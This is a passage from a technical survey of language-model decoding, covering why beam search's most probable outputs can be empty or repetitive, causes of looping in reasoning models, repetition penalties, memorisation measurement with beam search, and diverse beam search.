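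Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that researchers were blaming the model for a fault of the decoding rule. They drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from models for German, Nepali and Sinhala, each to and from English. On sentences similar to the training data, the distinct translations in those samples covered 16% to 58% of the total probability on average, but on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets they covered less than 1%. The beam search output was among the 1,000 samples for only 5% to 8% of those test sentences. An empty translation appeared at least once for 3% to 33% of test sentences, depending on the language pair, and usually only once in the 1,000 draws. The samples also matched the references' average length fairly well, while beam search translations were too short. This suggests that the model had learned roughly how long translations should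 be, but that its single most probable output did not reflect this well.

The most probable text can be untypical of what a model generates, a problem called the inadequacy of the mode. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple analogue with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about 0.003%, and nearly every real sequence has around ten tails. The mode is therefore untypical even when the probabilities are exactly right.

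But an untypical text can still be good. Yoshida and colleagues describe taking perfect 100-word stories and giving each word a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled. This works like the coin, with "spelled correctly" in place of heads. A typical story has about ten mistakes, while the most probable ones have none, so here the mode is better than almost any sample. The coin therefore explains why searching and sampling give different results, but not why searching gives worse ones.

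Yoshida and colleagues give an example in which a perfect model's likeliest output is a bad one. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a small fraction ε of the training examples instead contain one of 10 bad outputs, such as an empty text. A perfect model gives each good abstract a probability of (1 − ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad output ε/10, so each bad output is likelier than any good abstract once ε passes about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, sampling would return a bad output about once in a trillion draws, while an exact search for the likeliest output would return one every time. With only 20 good outputs, as for a very short sentence to translate, more than a third of the training examples would have to be bad before this happened.

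Yoshida and colleagues' argument allows for errors in real models, but it also predicts that the mode should fail more often when more good outputs are possible. There is decent evidence that it does. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) trained the same kind of Transformer on translation and on grammar correction, where a sentence has few good corrections. Translation quality peaked at beam width 4 and then dropped sharply. Grammar correction levelled off at around width 10 and never dropped, and beyond that width beam search found the mode for every sentence. The most probable correction held about 40% of the total probability on average. If this type of network were enough to cause a bias towards short outputs, the bias should have hurt both tasks.

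Large language models show the same pattern. Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find the single most likely output, or mode, for 1,000 instructions with the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and two instruction-tuned versions of it. The mode was empty for 70.7% of instructions with the base model, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Most of the instructions for which the base model had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer. Tuning on complete responses clearly helped, but other bad modes remained. Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 of the 1,000 instructions, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. These are small models from 2023, and the rates for current ones could be very different.

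The same experiments give some reason to keep using search. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the output length at values up to 12 tokens, the most probable translations were nearly always fluent and relevant, provided that the length allowed a full sentence. They then ran beam search on the base LLaMA model with a classifier trained to predict whether a partial text would lead to a good response. Human raters preferred the outputs produced with the classifier 55% of the time and those of ordinary beam search 30.5%. The classifier learned from a reward model's scores, though, so it may have improved quality generally as well as filtering out empty and repeated text.

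### Does beam search favour evenly spread information?

Meister and colleagues asked why small beams work so well if the most likely text is so poor. Their answer uses surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token, which is high when the token is unexpected. Some linguists hold that people prefer sentences that spread surprisal evenly. Beam search drops any text that takes a very surprising token, even if everything after it would be easy to predict, so its outputs contain few large spikes in surprisal. An empty translation has such a spike because its only token, the end-of-sequence marker, is very unexpected at the start.

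To make this precise, they look for a penalty R that would make exact search return the same text as beam search:

maximise log P(y | x) − λ R(y)

For greedy decoding, R adds up the squared gap between each token's surprisal and the lowest surprisal available at that step. As λ grows without limit, the penalty rules out any departure from the top token, so the highest-scoring text is the greedy one. A similar penalty on whole sets of texts gives beam search. The result is correct but not very informative by itself, because a large enough penalty for departing from greedy decoding must produce greedy decoding.

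The experiments are stronger evidence. Meister and colleagues tried other penalties, including one that adds up the squared surprisals. In the Thai headline, the empty translation's one token has a surprisal of 7.91, which squares to 62.6. If the longer translation's 9.60 were spread evenly over 12 tokens, each would have 0.8 and the squares would total only 7.7, so the full sentence would win easily under this kind of penalty. In their English–French test, plain beam search fell to 14.7 at width 500, while every version with a penalty scored between 35.1 and 36.4.

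But one of those corrected versions was ordinary length normalisation, so most of the recovery doesn't depend on evenness. Among the new penalties, the two that measure evenness most directly (the variance of surprisal and its change from one token to the next) did worst. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because neither penalises high surprisal itself. The results fit a simpler explanation in which small beams help by avoiding very improbable tokens, and evenly spread surprisal is largely a by-product.

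Minimum Bayes risk decoding, the alternative that Eikema and Aziz propose, samples a set of translations and picks the one most similar to the rest on average, instead of searching for probable text. An empty translation loses because it resembles none of the others. They used METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference, both to choose among 30 samples and to score the results, which gives the method an advantage in this comparison. It beat beam search by 26.0 to 24.3 on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets but lost by 34.4 to 37.1 on German. A single random sample did worse than either method, at 21.8 and 23.6, so even a model with a sound distribution overall can need a good rule for choosing one output from it.

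### Where beam search is still in use

Beam search remains common where the input largely fixes the length and content of the output. Wang and colleagues say it suits translation and summarisation well but stories and dialogue poorly. For large language models, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the useful beam width at 2 to 5. Some researchers also run beam search over whole reasoning steps, which is a different use because a separate model usually does the scoring.

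Modern translation models still gain from a modest beam, though the gain varies by language. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) translated from English into 124 languages with NLLB-200, a 3.3-billion-parameter translation model, at beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. About half the languages did best at width 7, and the rest peaked at smaller widths. They then tried to predict the gains from widening the beam from 1 to 7, using features such as the target language's word order and the amount of web text in it. On 364 language pairs, these features explained 53% of the variation in how much more probable the translations became, but only 9% of the variation in how much better they became. Even at small widths, then, a more probable translation is not necessarily a better one. The study did not test wide beams,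 so it can't show whether newer models' translation quality still collapses at large widths.

In a more recent use of beam search, the goal is to find probable text, so the question of quality doesn't arise. Language models memorise parts of their training data, which matters for privacy and copyright. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely a model is to reproduce a passage almost word for word. They give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and count any continuation within five token edits of the original as a near match. Estimating a probability of 0.001 by sampling would take about 100,000 samples per passage. Beam search at width 20 takes about as much computation as 20 samples and returns up to 800 continuations with their exact probabilities under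 top-k sampling. The sum of the near matches' probabilities is a lower bound on the true probability.

The method works because memorised text is very predictable. For a 50-token continuation to have a probability of at least 0.001, its token probabilities must have a geometric mean of at least about 0.87, and at most 9 tokens can differ from the model's top choice. Beam search seldom discards such text. Its tendency to return near-identical outputs, usually a drawback, is also useful here because Cooper and colleagues want to collect small variants of the same passage.

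The 13-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA model had a 14.3% chance of producing one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Including the near matches that beam search found raised the probability to at least 71.6%. Cooper and colleagues also tested 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of them exactly and 1.62% nearly exactly, while beam search identified 2.57% that had at least a 0.001 chance of being reproduced nearly word for word. Part of that gap comes from the looser test, which a passage can pass even if the model would reproduce it only once in a thousand attempts. The rates stayed close to zero on Wikipedia text written after the model's training data ended.

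## Why do greedy and beam search repeat themselves?

In long, open-ended writing, greedy decoding and beam search often produce a sensible sentence or two and then repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. Researchers call this repetition text degeneration, a term that also covers bland and incoherent output. In translation, beam search with a wide beam tends to have the opposite problem and stop too early.

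Holtzman, Buys and colleagues published the best-known measurements of repetition in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They prompted GPT-2 Large, a 762-million-parameter base model from OpenAI, with the first 1 to 40 tokens of web pages and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

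| Text | Repetitive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model, and is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. That mean is about 8% for the human text and about 67% for the greedy text. Human writing regularly uses improbable words because those words carry the information. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so they don't write text in which every word is predictable.

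Beam search scores much better than greedy decoding here, partly because wider beams gave shorter continuations, which have less room to loop. At widths of 64 and above, GPT-2 Large tended to stop immediately after the prompt, much as translation models can return an empty sentence.

### How a loop sustains itself

Repeating a sentence tends to make it more probable, so its initial high probability doesn't fully explain why it keeps coming back. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They ran this comparison on thousands of sentences, repeating each one up to 100 times and feeding the result to a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. The average probability rose with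 further copies until it levelled off.

This self-reinforcement occurred even when the "sentence" was a string of random tokens. The model can't have learned it from frequent repetition in its human-written text, where only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to copy whatever followed the same words earlier, a shortcut that often works well for names and set phrases. The probability of a repeated sentence also rose faster and further when the sentence was more probable to begin with, and greedy decoding produces such sentences.

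Suppose a loop is ten tokens long and each token has reached a probability of 0.9. Sampling would repeat all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so it would soon leave the loop. Greedy decoding repeats them every time, as long as each remains the most probable token. If the probabilities climb to 0.99, even sampling has a 90% chance of repeating the loop. Beam search is also unlikely to leave it, because ten tokens at 0.99 lower a text's log-probability by only 0.1, while ten tokens at the 8% typical of human writing lower it by about 25.

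Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on artificially repeated sentences, using a penalty that trained it to give each new copy a lower probability. This greatly reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting real text, which supports the view that self-reinforcement was a cause of the loops.

### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, traced the problem to ordinary repetition in human writing. They measured it with rep-2, the share of adjacent word pairs that repeat an earlier pair in the text. "The cat saw the cat" has four pairs, and the last repeats the first, so its rep-2 is 25%. They sorted the text in each of five datasets by rep-2, split it into six equal parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Under greedy decoding, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and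 amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

Repetitive documents may differ from others in topic or style, so this correlation is not conclusive. In a second, more convincing experiment, Li and colleagues trained models on the full datasets but randomly hid repeated phrases from the attention mechanism, the part of the network that draws on earlier words. Repetition in the output fell substantially.

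They also looked at the two changes that people usually credit with solving the problem, larger models and instruction tuning. In Meta's OPT family, repetition dropped sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then improved little, and the 66-billion-parameter model was still highly repetitive. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the result depended on the tuning data:

| Llama 2 7B | Rep-2 of the tuning data | Rep-2 of the output |
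|---|---|---|
| Not tuned | – | 47.8% |
| Tuned on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Tuned on Alpaca and Wikipedia-based instructions | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Tuned on Wikipedia-based instructions | 10.3% | 54.1% |

Training on instructions did not help by itself, since the Wikipedia-based set made the model slightly worse. But Alpaca differs from that set in response length as well as repetition. Its responses are mostly short, and a model that learns to stop early has fewer chances to repeat itself.

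### Texts that never end

A loop may never end, because neither greedy decoding nor beam search is guaranteed to stop. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* that both methods can run forever, even on a model that gives endless texts a total probability of zero. The proof uses a network in which the end token always has some probability but always ranks last.

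If a model has a tiny vocabulary in which the end token has a probability of 1% at every step and every other token has more, sampling stops after 100 tokens on average, and the chance of continuing past 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. Greedy decoding never stops, because another token always ranks higher. Beam search drops the end token for the same reason, and top-k and top-p sampling can too.

The theorem shows only that such models exist. In practice, Welleck and colleagues found that a 117-million-parameter GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, had not ended 37.9% of its greedy continuations by the 500-token limit. Some of those texts might have ended later, but the human-written continuations didn't cluster at the limit like this. A wider beam is more likely to keep a candidate that contains the end token. With an older type of network and a limit of 1,500 tokens, the share of unfinished texts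 was 12.4% for greedy decoding, 1.4% with a beam width of 2 and 0.25% with a width of 4.

Welleck and colleagues also built a self-terminating version of GPT-2, in which the probability of the end token rises at every step. All its texts ended, but its perplexity on real text worsened from 20.9 to 27.3. A text that ends can still repeat itself. One of their smaller self-terminating models wrote "of the Order" about a dozen times before a full stop.

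### Looping in reasoning models

*LZ Penalty* (2025) notes that recent frontier chat models largely don't need protection against repetition, even under greedy decoding. Reasoning models have since brought the problem back, and the most thorough study of why is *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025).

They ran nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition papers, with 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures and up to 30,000 tokens per response. They counted a response as looping if a 30-token sequence appeared in it at least 20 times. This threshold is deliberately strict. When they counted any 10-token sequence that appeared ten times, the rate for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, rose from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a long formula that the model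 needed repeatedly.

| Model | Responses that loop at temperature zero |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The last three rows are the most informative. Developers trained the OpenThinker3 models by distillation, using chains of thought written by a larger "teacher" model, QwQ-32B. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher. The 1.5-billion-parameter student loops about seven times as often, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of looping.

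Models also tended to loop more on harder problems. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest, with difficulty ranked by the model's accuracy at temperature 0.8. The Phi-4 models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated lines announcing it, such as "We'll produce answer in plain text."

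### Two ways into a loop

Pipis and colleagues call the first mechanism risk aversion. At some point in a proof, the training examples either take the right next step, which is hard to identify, or do something easy, such as restating a known fact. Their Proposition 3.1 supposes that there are n equally common situations, each with its own correct step. In every situation, the training examples take the correct step with probability 1 − p and the easy action with probability p. If a model can't tell the situations apart, the best fit to the data gives

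P(easy action) = p  and  P(each hard action) = (1 − p) / n

When p = 0.3 and n = 5, the right step has a probability of 0.70 in each situation, and greedy decoding on a perfect model would always take it. A model that can't distinguish the five situations must spread that 0.70 evenly over five steps, which leaves 0.14 for each. The easy action is available in every situation, so it keeps its 0.30 and greedy decoding picks it. Even three indistinguishable situations would be enough at this value of p. If the easy action leads back to the same decision, as restating a fact does, greedy decoding will take it again.

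One AIME problem asks about twelve letters randomly grouped into pairs, with each pair written in alphabetical order. The student model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, counted the pairings correctly and then endlessly repeated that each word is "the two letters in order". Pipis and colleagues cut the text just before the final loop and had the student and its teacher each continue it greedily five times. All five of the student's continuations looped, and none of the teacher's did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and had GPT-5 judge whether each contained a key insight. Only one of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. This is a single problem, but the result fits the proposition well, since the student gave far less probability to the useful steps.

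The second mechanism can cause repetition even when no step is hard. Suppose that five approaches are equally good, so a perfect model would give each 20%. A trained model will be slightly off, with perhaps 22% for one and 18% for another. These errors tend to persist when the model returns to the decision, so greedy decoding keeps choosing the same approach. If they changed at random each time, it would try different ones. On another AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B made a mistake in a digit sum, ran into a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times.

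Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by training a small Transformer to find a goal at the end of one of five branches, returning to the start after each wrong guess. Under greedy decoding, it visited its most-used branch almost 12 times on average and found the goal in 44% of trials. Self-reinforcement could explain some of this repetition, because earlier visits remain in the text the model reads. But the second-ranked branch, which greedy decoding never takes, also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits to the start, so part of the bias must come from what the model learned.

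Self-reinforcement can still make either kind of loop harder to leave. In a separate test of the first mechanism, Pipis and colleagues made one in every thousand training examples a pure loop. This barely changed how the model behaved at the start of a text, but once a loop had begun, the probability of continuing it climbed towards 1. A few pages of repeated text in a large training set might have a similar effect on real models.

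### What a higher temperature changes

All nine models looped less as the temperature rose. The benefit depends on the size of the underlying error. In the branch-finding task, the model's probabilities were nearly right, and every positive temperature tested raised accuracy from 44% to about 99%. At temperature 1, its texts were as short as a perfect model's.

A higher temperature does less for a step the model has not learned to identify. In the example with p = 0.3, sampling at temperature 1 takes the right step 14% of the time, compared with 70% for a perfect model. Doubling the temperature raises this only to 15.5%, because it flattens the probabilities without adding information about which step is right. In a version of the graph task with this kind of difficulty, the model at temperature 1 wrote texts 2.7 times as long as a perfect model's and reached the goal 72% of the time. The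 OpenThinker3 students also wrote longer chains than their teacher at high temperatures, even after most of the loops had gone. Pipis and colleagues therefore describe temperature as a stopgap and suggest changes to training, such as adding hints at points that are hard for a student.

### The repetition penalty

A more direct remedy is to lower the score of any token that has already appeared. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, divide its logit by a number θ before applying softmax:

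P(v) = exp(s(v) / (T · I(v))) / Σ exp(s(u) / (T · I(u)))

T is the temperature, and I(v) is θ if the model has already generated token v and 1 otherwise. Keskar and colleagues recommend θ of about 1.2 with near-greedy decoding. If a used token has a logit of 6 and a new one has 5.5, a θ of 1.2 cuts the first to 5 and the new token wins. They warn that the penalty works only if the model's probabilities are reliable enough for its second choice to be a good one. DoLa also tends to repeat itself, and its developers pair it with this penalty.

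The strength of the penalty depends on the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but the penalty then lowers the used token's logit from 16 to 13.3, a cut of 2.7 instead of 1. Dividing a negative logit by 1.2 would raise it, so common implementations multiply negative logits by θ instead.

A more practical problem is that useful text often repeats itself. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, set the repetition penalty θ to 1.3 on a small Google Gemma 4 model and asked for a Rust program. In 22 of 30 attempts the code degraded until it hit the length limit. The program needed the command "writeln!" many times, and once the penalty had made that command less likely, the model wrote "writable!", which doesn't exist in Rust. Refusals turned into "I cannot help with thus". A setting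 of 1.15 left the code intact, and the largest Gemma 4 model tolerated 1.3 in the same test. Contrastive search penalises similar internal representations rather than identical tokens, so it avoids a blanket ban on reuse.

A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the logit of every token already used, so the overall level of the logits doesn't matter. It still penalizes legitimate reuse as well as loops. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system that used greedy decoding to explain financial software and got stuck in loops in 75% to 80% of batch runs. A presence penalty of 1.2 eliminated one of its three kinds of loop. Beam search at width 5 eliminated all three, but only with a setting that ends the search as soon as five texts are complete. Without that setting, 60% of runs still had repetition. These results come from one company's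 workload, where outputs had a natural end point, unlike open-ended stories, but they fit the finding that a modest beam helps texts finish.

### What developers recommend now

Developers of reasoning models now advise against greedy decoding, and looping is one of their main reasons. Qwen's documentation for Qwen3 tells users not to use greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can cause "endless repetitions". AlphaNeural's copy of the Qwen3 model card also suggests a presence penalty of up to 2, but warns that high values can make the model mix languages and perform slightly worse. The model card for the later Qwen3.6, as quoted in PhilippeEiffel's Hugging Face post *Inconsistent parameters recommendation*, recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5 for reasoning tasks with thinking switched off.

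Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and says that lower values may cause looping or worse performance. Google's newer Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore the temperature setting, so users can't ask for greedy decoding. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) gives the usual temperature range across developers as 0.6 to 1.

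### Do newer models still loop?

Language models can loop even with sampling, though much less often on ordinary tasks. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) wrote 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long division to many digits and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Open reasoning models looped on 15% to 62% of them. With thinking switched on, Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on 5.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 on 4.7%, and neither looped on AIME 2025. Loops of repeated sentences occurred mostly in reasoning models, while loops of repeated digits affected every type of model and persisted at temperature 1.0.

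Larger models did not consistently repeat themselves less on these problems. The repetition rate fell from 62% to 50% between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but stayed near 30% across three sizes of Qwen3. The benefit of size that Pipis and colleagues found may therefore depend on the task.

Evidence on later closed models is more limited. On Google's developer forum, one user reports in *Infinite looping Thinking steps for Gemini 3 APIs* that about 30% of requests with long, complex prompts failed. Another, in *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, reports a rate of 3% to 5% when sending more than 100 prompts at once. These individual complaints show that the problem occurs, but not how common it is.

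Lazaridis and colleagues give firmer numbers on looping in the open Gemma 4 models of 2026, run at temperature 0.7. Asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model looped in 7 of 8 attempts. In one of these it listed 47 entries, mostly correct, and then wrote "Volans" for all the rest. The 31-billion-parameter model looped in 5 of 8 attempts to list the episodes of *The Wire* with thinking on, and in none with it off. Editing a small number of neurons or other internal components in each of four models cut the number of looping responses to new prompts from 46 to 12 out of 384.

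When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed longer responses, the two larger edited models often failed in another way, generating thousands of tokens that rechecked and rephrased a fact they couldn't recall, without settling on an answer. This resembles the risk aversion that Pipis and colleagues describe, since restating the question is easy and the model can't produce the step that would end the search. A penalty on repeated tokens would do little to stop this, because the wording keeps changing.

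## Does diverse beam search give useful variety?

Beam search can also return several nearly identical outputs. *Diverse Beam Search* (Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows six captions that beam search produced for one photo. All six describe a black bear standing in grass or in a field, such as "A black bear standing in a grassy field" and "A black bear standing in a field of grass". This doesn't matter to someone who wants a single caption, but a person or program choosing from the list has almost nothing to choose between.

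Beam search produces near-copies because of how it prunes. Suppose the beam width is 3, the most probable partial text has a probability of 0.010 and the second has 0.001. If the first text's three best next tokens have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, the extended texts have probabilities of 0.0030, 0.0020 and 0.0015. Even if the second text's best next token has a probability of 0.90, its extended text reaches only 0.0009, so beam search drops it. The three remaining texts differ only in their last token. This repeats as the texts grow, so the finished ones tend to share a long opening and differ in a few late words.

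### Groups and penalties

Diverse beam search splits the beam into groups and runs a small beam search in each. At every step the groups move in a fixed order. Group 1 uses the ordinary scores. Group 2 then chooses its tokens, with a penalty on any token that group 1 has just chosen, and group 3 has a penalty on the choices of both. In the simplest version, the score for adding token v to a partial text y is

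score(v) = log P(y, v | x) − λ n(v)

Here P(y, v | x) is the probability of the longer text, n(v) is the number of times earlier groups chose v at the same step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The general objective for group g adds a measure of dissimilarity, Δ, between each of its texts and each earlier group:

maximise Σ [ log P(y | x) + λ Σ Δ(y, Yₕ) ]

The outer sum runs over the texts y in group g, and the inner sum runs over the earlier groups Y₁ to Yg₋₁. Choosing the texts of all the groups together would be better in principle, but there are far too many combinations to compare. The search therefore chooses each group's texts with the earlier groups held fixed, so the results depend on the order of the groups.

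Suppose each group holds one text, the texts are identical so far, and the next token can be A, B or C, with probabilities 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. Group 1 takes A. With λ at 0.5, A scores −0.69 − 0.5 = −1.19 for group 2 and B scores −1.05, so group 2 takes B. For group 3, A still scores −1.19, but B has fallen to −1.55 and C scores −1.90, so group 3 takes A again. Group 6 is the first to take C.

The diversity penalty discourages groups from producing similar text but does not forbid it. The algorithm prevents duplicates only within a group, so two groups can return the same sentence. For example, "A black dog is standing in the grass" appears twice in the diverse captions for the bear photo.

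The method takes little longer than a beam search of the same total width, because group 2 can process one token while group 1 processes the next. Group 1 has no diversity penalty, so the list always includes what an ordinary beam search of that group's width would find. But Vijayakumar and colleagues got their best results with one text per group, which makes group 1 the same as greedy decoding.

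### What counts as a repeat?

Counting tokens by position is a crude test of similarity. "The cat sat down" and "Then the cat sat down" have no word in the same position, so the second would incur no penalty. Two quite different sentences would incur one if both happened to have "the" as their ninth word. Vijayakumar and colleagues tried three alternatives:

- A cumulative penalty shrinks as two texts diverge, in proportion to exp(−d/Γ), where d is the number of positions at which they already differ and Γ controls how fast the penalty fades.
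- An n-gram penalty applies to short word sequences that earlier groups have used, wherever they occur.
- An embedding penalty compares word vectors, so close synonyms also count as repeats.

All of these beat ordinary beam search, but the simple count did best on captions.

*SPADE* (2026), a study of search suggestions, argues that counting tokens misses suggestions that mean the same thing in different words and penalises legitimate variations, such as "hot pot restaurant" and "hot pot nearby". However, it lists the same two phrases as near-duplicates when criticising ordinary beam search. How different two outputs should be depends on the task, so a fixed penalty can't determine it.

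### Best in the list or top of the list

Vijayakumar and colleagues compared standard and diverse beam search at a total width of 20, using the small recurrent networks of the time. They scored generated image captions and questions about images with SPICE, which measures how well the objects, attributes and relations in a sentence match those in human-written references. For each input, they reported the score of the model's most probable output and the best score among all 20 outputs. The best score is an oracle score, because picking that output requires knowing the references.

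| Task | Top output, ordinary / diverse | Best of 20, ordinary / diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Captions, COCO photos (SPICE) | 16.27 / 16.78 | 27.34 / 28.09 |
| Captions, PASCAL-50S photos (SPICE) | 4.93 / 5.36 | 8.74 / 9.29 |
| Questions about images (SPICE) | 15.17 / 16.49 | 26.74 / 27.94 |
| English–French translation (BLEU) | 13.52 / 13.69 | 18.44 / 18.77 |

Diverse beam search beat ordinary beam search in every comparison, but the gains are small next to the gap between the two columns. On COCO, always picking the best output from a list of ordinary beams would add 11 points, and switching to diverse beams would add only another 0.75. Even near-copies differ enough for one to match the references much better than another. In translation, an older method that uses an extra language model to penalise generic output had a slightly higher oracle score than diverse beam search, at 18.86.

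The improvement in the top output is more surprising, since the penalty is meant to make the outputs differ. On PASCAL-50S, the most probable caption in the diverse list had an average log-probability of −6.53, compared with −6.91 for ordinary beam search. Ordinary beam search had filled so much of its beam with near-copies that it missed more probable captions.

People preferred the diverse captions for about 60% of images. The share was 51% for the simplest images and 84% for the most complex, which makes sense because a crowded scene allows more good descriptions.

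### Variety needs a chooser

Three of the six diverse captions for the bear photo mention a bear, and the other three mention a dog. If the photo shows one animal, half the list is wrong, and a person or model has to check the photo to tell which half. The captions in the ordinary list all name the same animal, so they are either all right or all wrong about it. Diversity makes the list more likely to contain a right answer, but it can also make a randomly chosen item less likely to be right.

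*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) measured this trade-off with a different method, which samples 100 solutions and then selects ten that differ in meaning. On 50 GSM8K problems with Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, 50.2% of the solutions selected at the most diverse setting were correct, compared with 68.2% of ordinary samples. The share of problems with at least one correct solution among the ten hardly changed, at 91.5% and 92.5%, so the extra variety consisted largely of wrong answers. On 100 harder problems from MATH500, a similar selection raised that share from 73.5% to 77.7%.

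Even when a list of generated answers includes a correct one, the selection step can miss it. In *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025) used their own decoding method to generate ten answers per question with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. On average across their tasks, the list contained a correct answer for 68.8% of questions, but a judge model picked a correct one for 62.5%.

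In some tasks, the user can choose among several outputs, as when a programmer tests several versions of a program or a shopper looks through a list of recommendations. *MindRec* (2025), a recommendation system, lowers the score of any candidate that overlaps with those already selected. This gave more accurate and more varied recommendations than either ordinary beam search or a ban on exact duplicates.

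Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, used diverse beam search to generate candidate answers to factual questions, because ordinary beam search gave too many minor variants of one answer. With Mistral, Mixtral and two T5 models, the right answer was often in the top 10 to 40 candidates even when the model's first choice was wrong. A ranking model then chose among the candidates using the shortest paths in Wikidata, a public database of facts, between each candidate and the people or things named in the question.

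### Diverse beams or plain sampling?

Sampling several times is the obvious alternative, since it needs no groups or penalties. Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models*, had people rate ten replies to each of 100 lines of film dialogue. In the table, "clustering" means generating 100 replies, grouping those with similar meanings and keeping ten likely ones from different groups.

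| Method | Fluency | Adequacy | Interest | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 10 | 0.950 | 0.621 | 0.336 | 0.45 |
| The same with a diversity penalty | 0.923 | 0.599 | 0.366 | 0.37 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 0.758 | 0.399 | 0.388 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, width 100, then clustering | 0.944 | 0.599 | 0.346 | 0.70 |
| Top-k sampling (k = 10), then clustering | 0.852 | 0.494 | 0.372 | 0.76 |

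The penalty made the replies slightly more interesting but their wording less varied. It made almost no difference to image captions. But Ippolito and colleagues describe a version without groups, which compares each candidate with the partial texts kept at the previous step, and they took λ from the original paper instead of tuning it. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the full algorithm. They recommend sampling more outputs than needed and filtering them, because very wide beams require a lot of computation.

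Diverse beam search also did poorly on open-ended text with a newer model. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct 50 prompts from web pages and ran diverse beam search with ten groups and a penalty of 1.0. Only 58% of the word pairs across the ten outputs were distinct, compared with 83% for sampling at temperature 0.6, and the outputs were also closer in meaning. The diverse beam search outputs were much more probable, with an average log-probability of −15.0, compared with −39.6 for sampling.

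Instruction tuning probably explains part of this, because it sharpens the model's predictions. If the top token has a probability of 0.95 and the next has 0.03, their log-probabilities differ by about 3.5, so a penalty of 1.0 changes the choice only after four groups have taken the top token. Vijayakumar and colleagues found that penalties of 0.2 to 0.8 worked well on most of their tasks, but their models were much less certain. A stronger penalty is risky, since they found that excessive values produced ungrammatical text.

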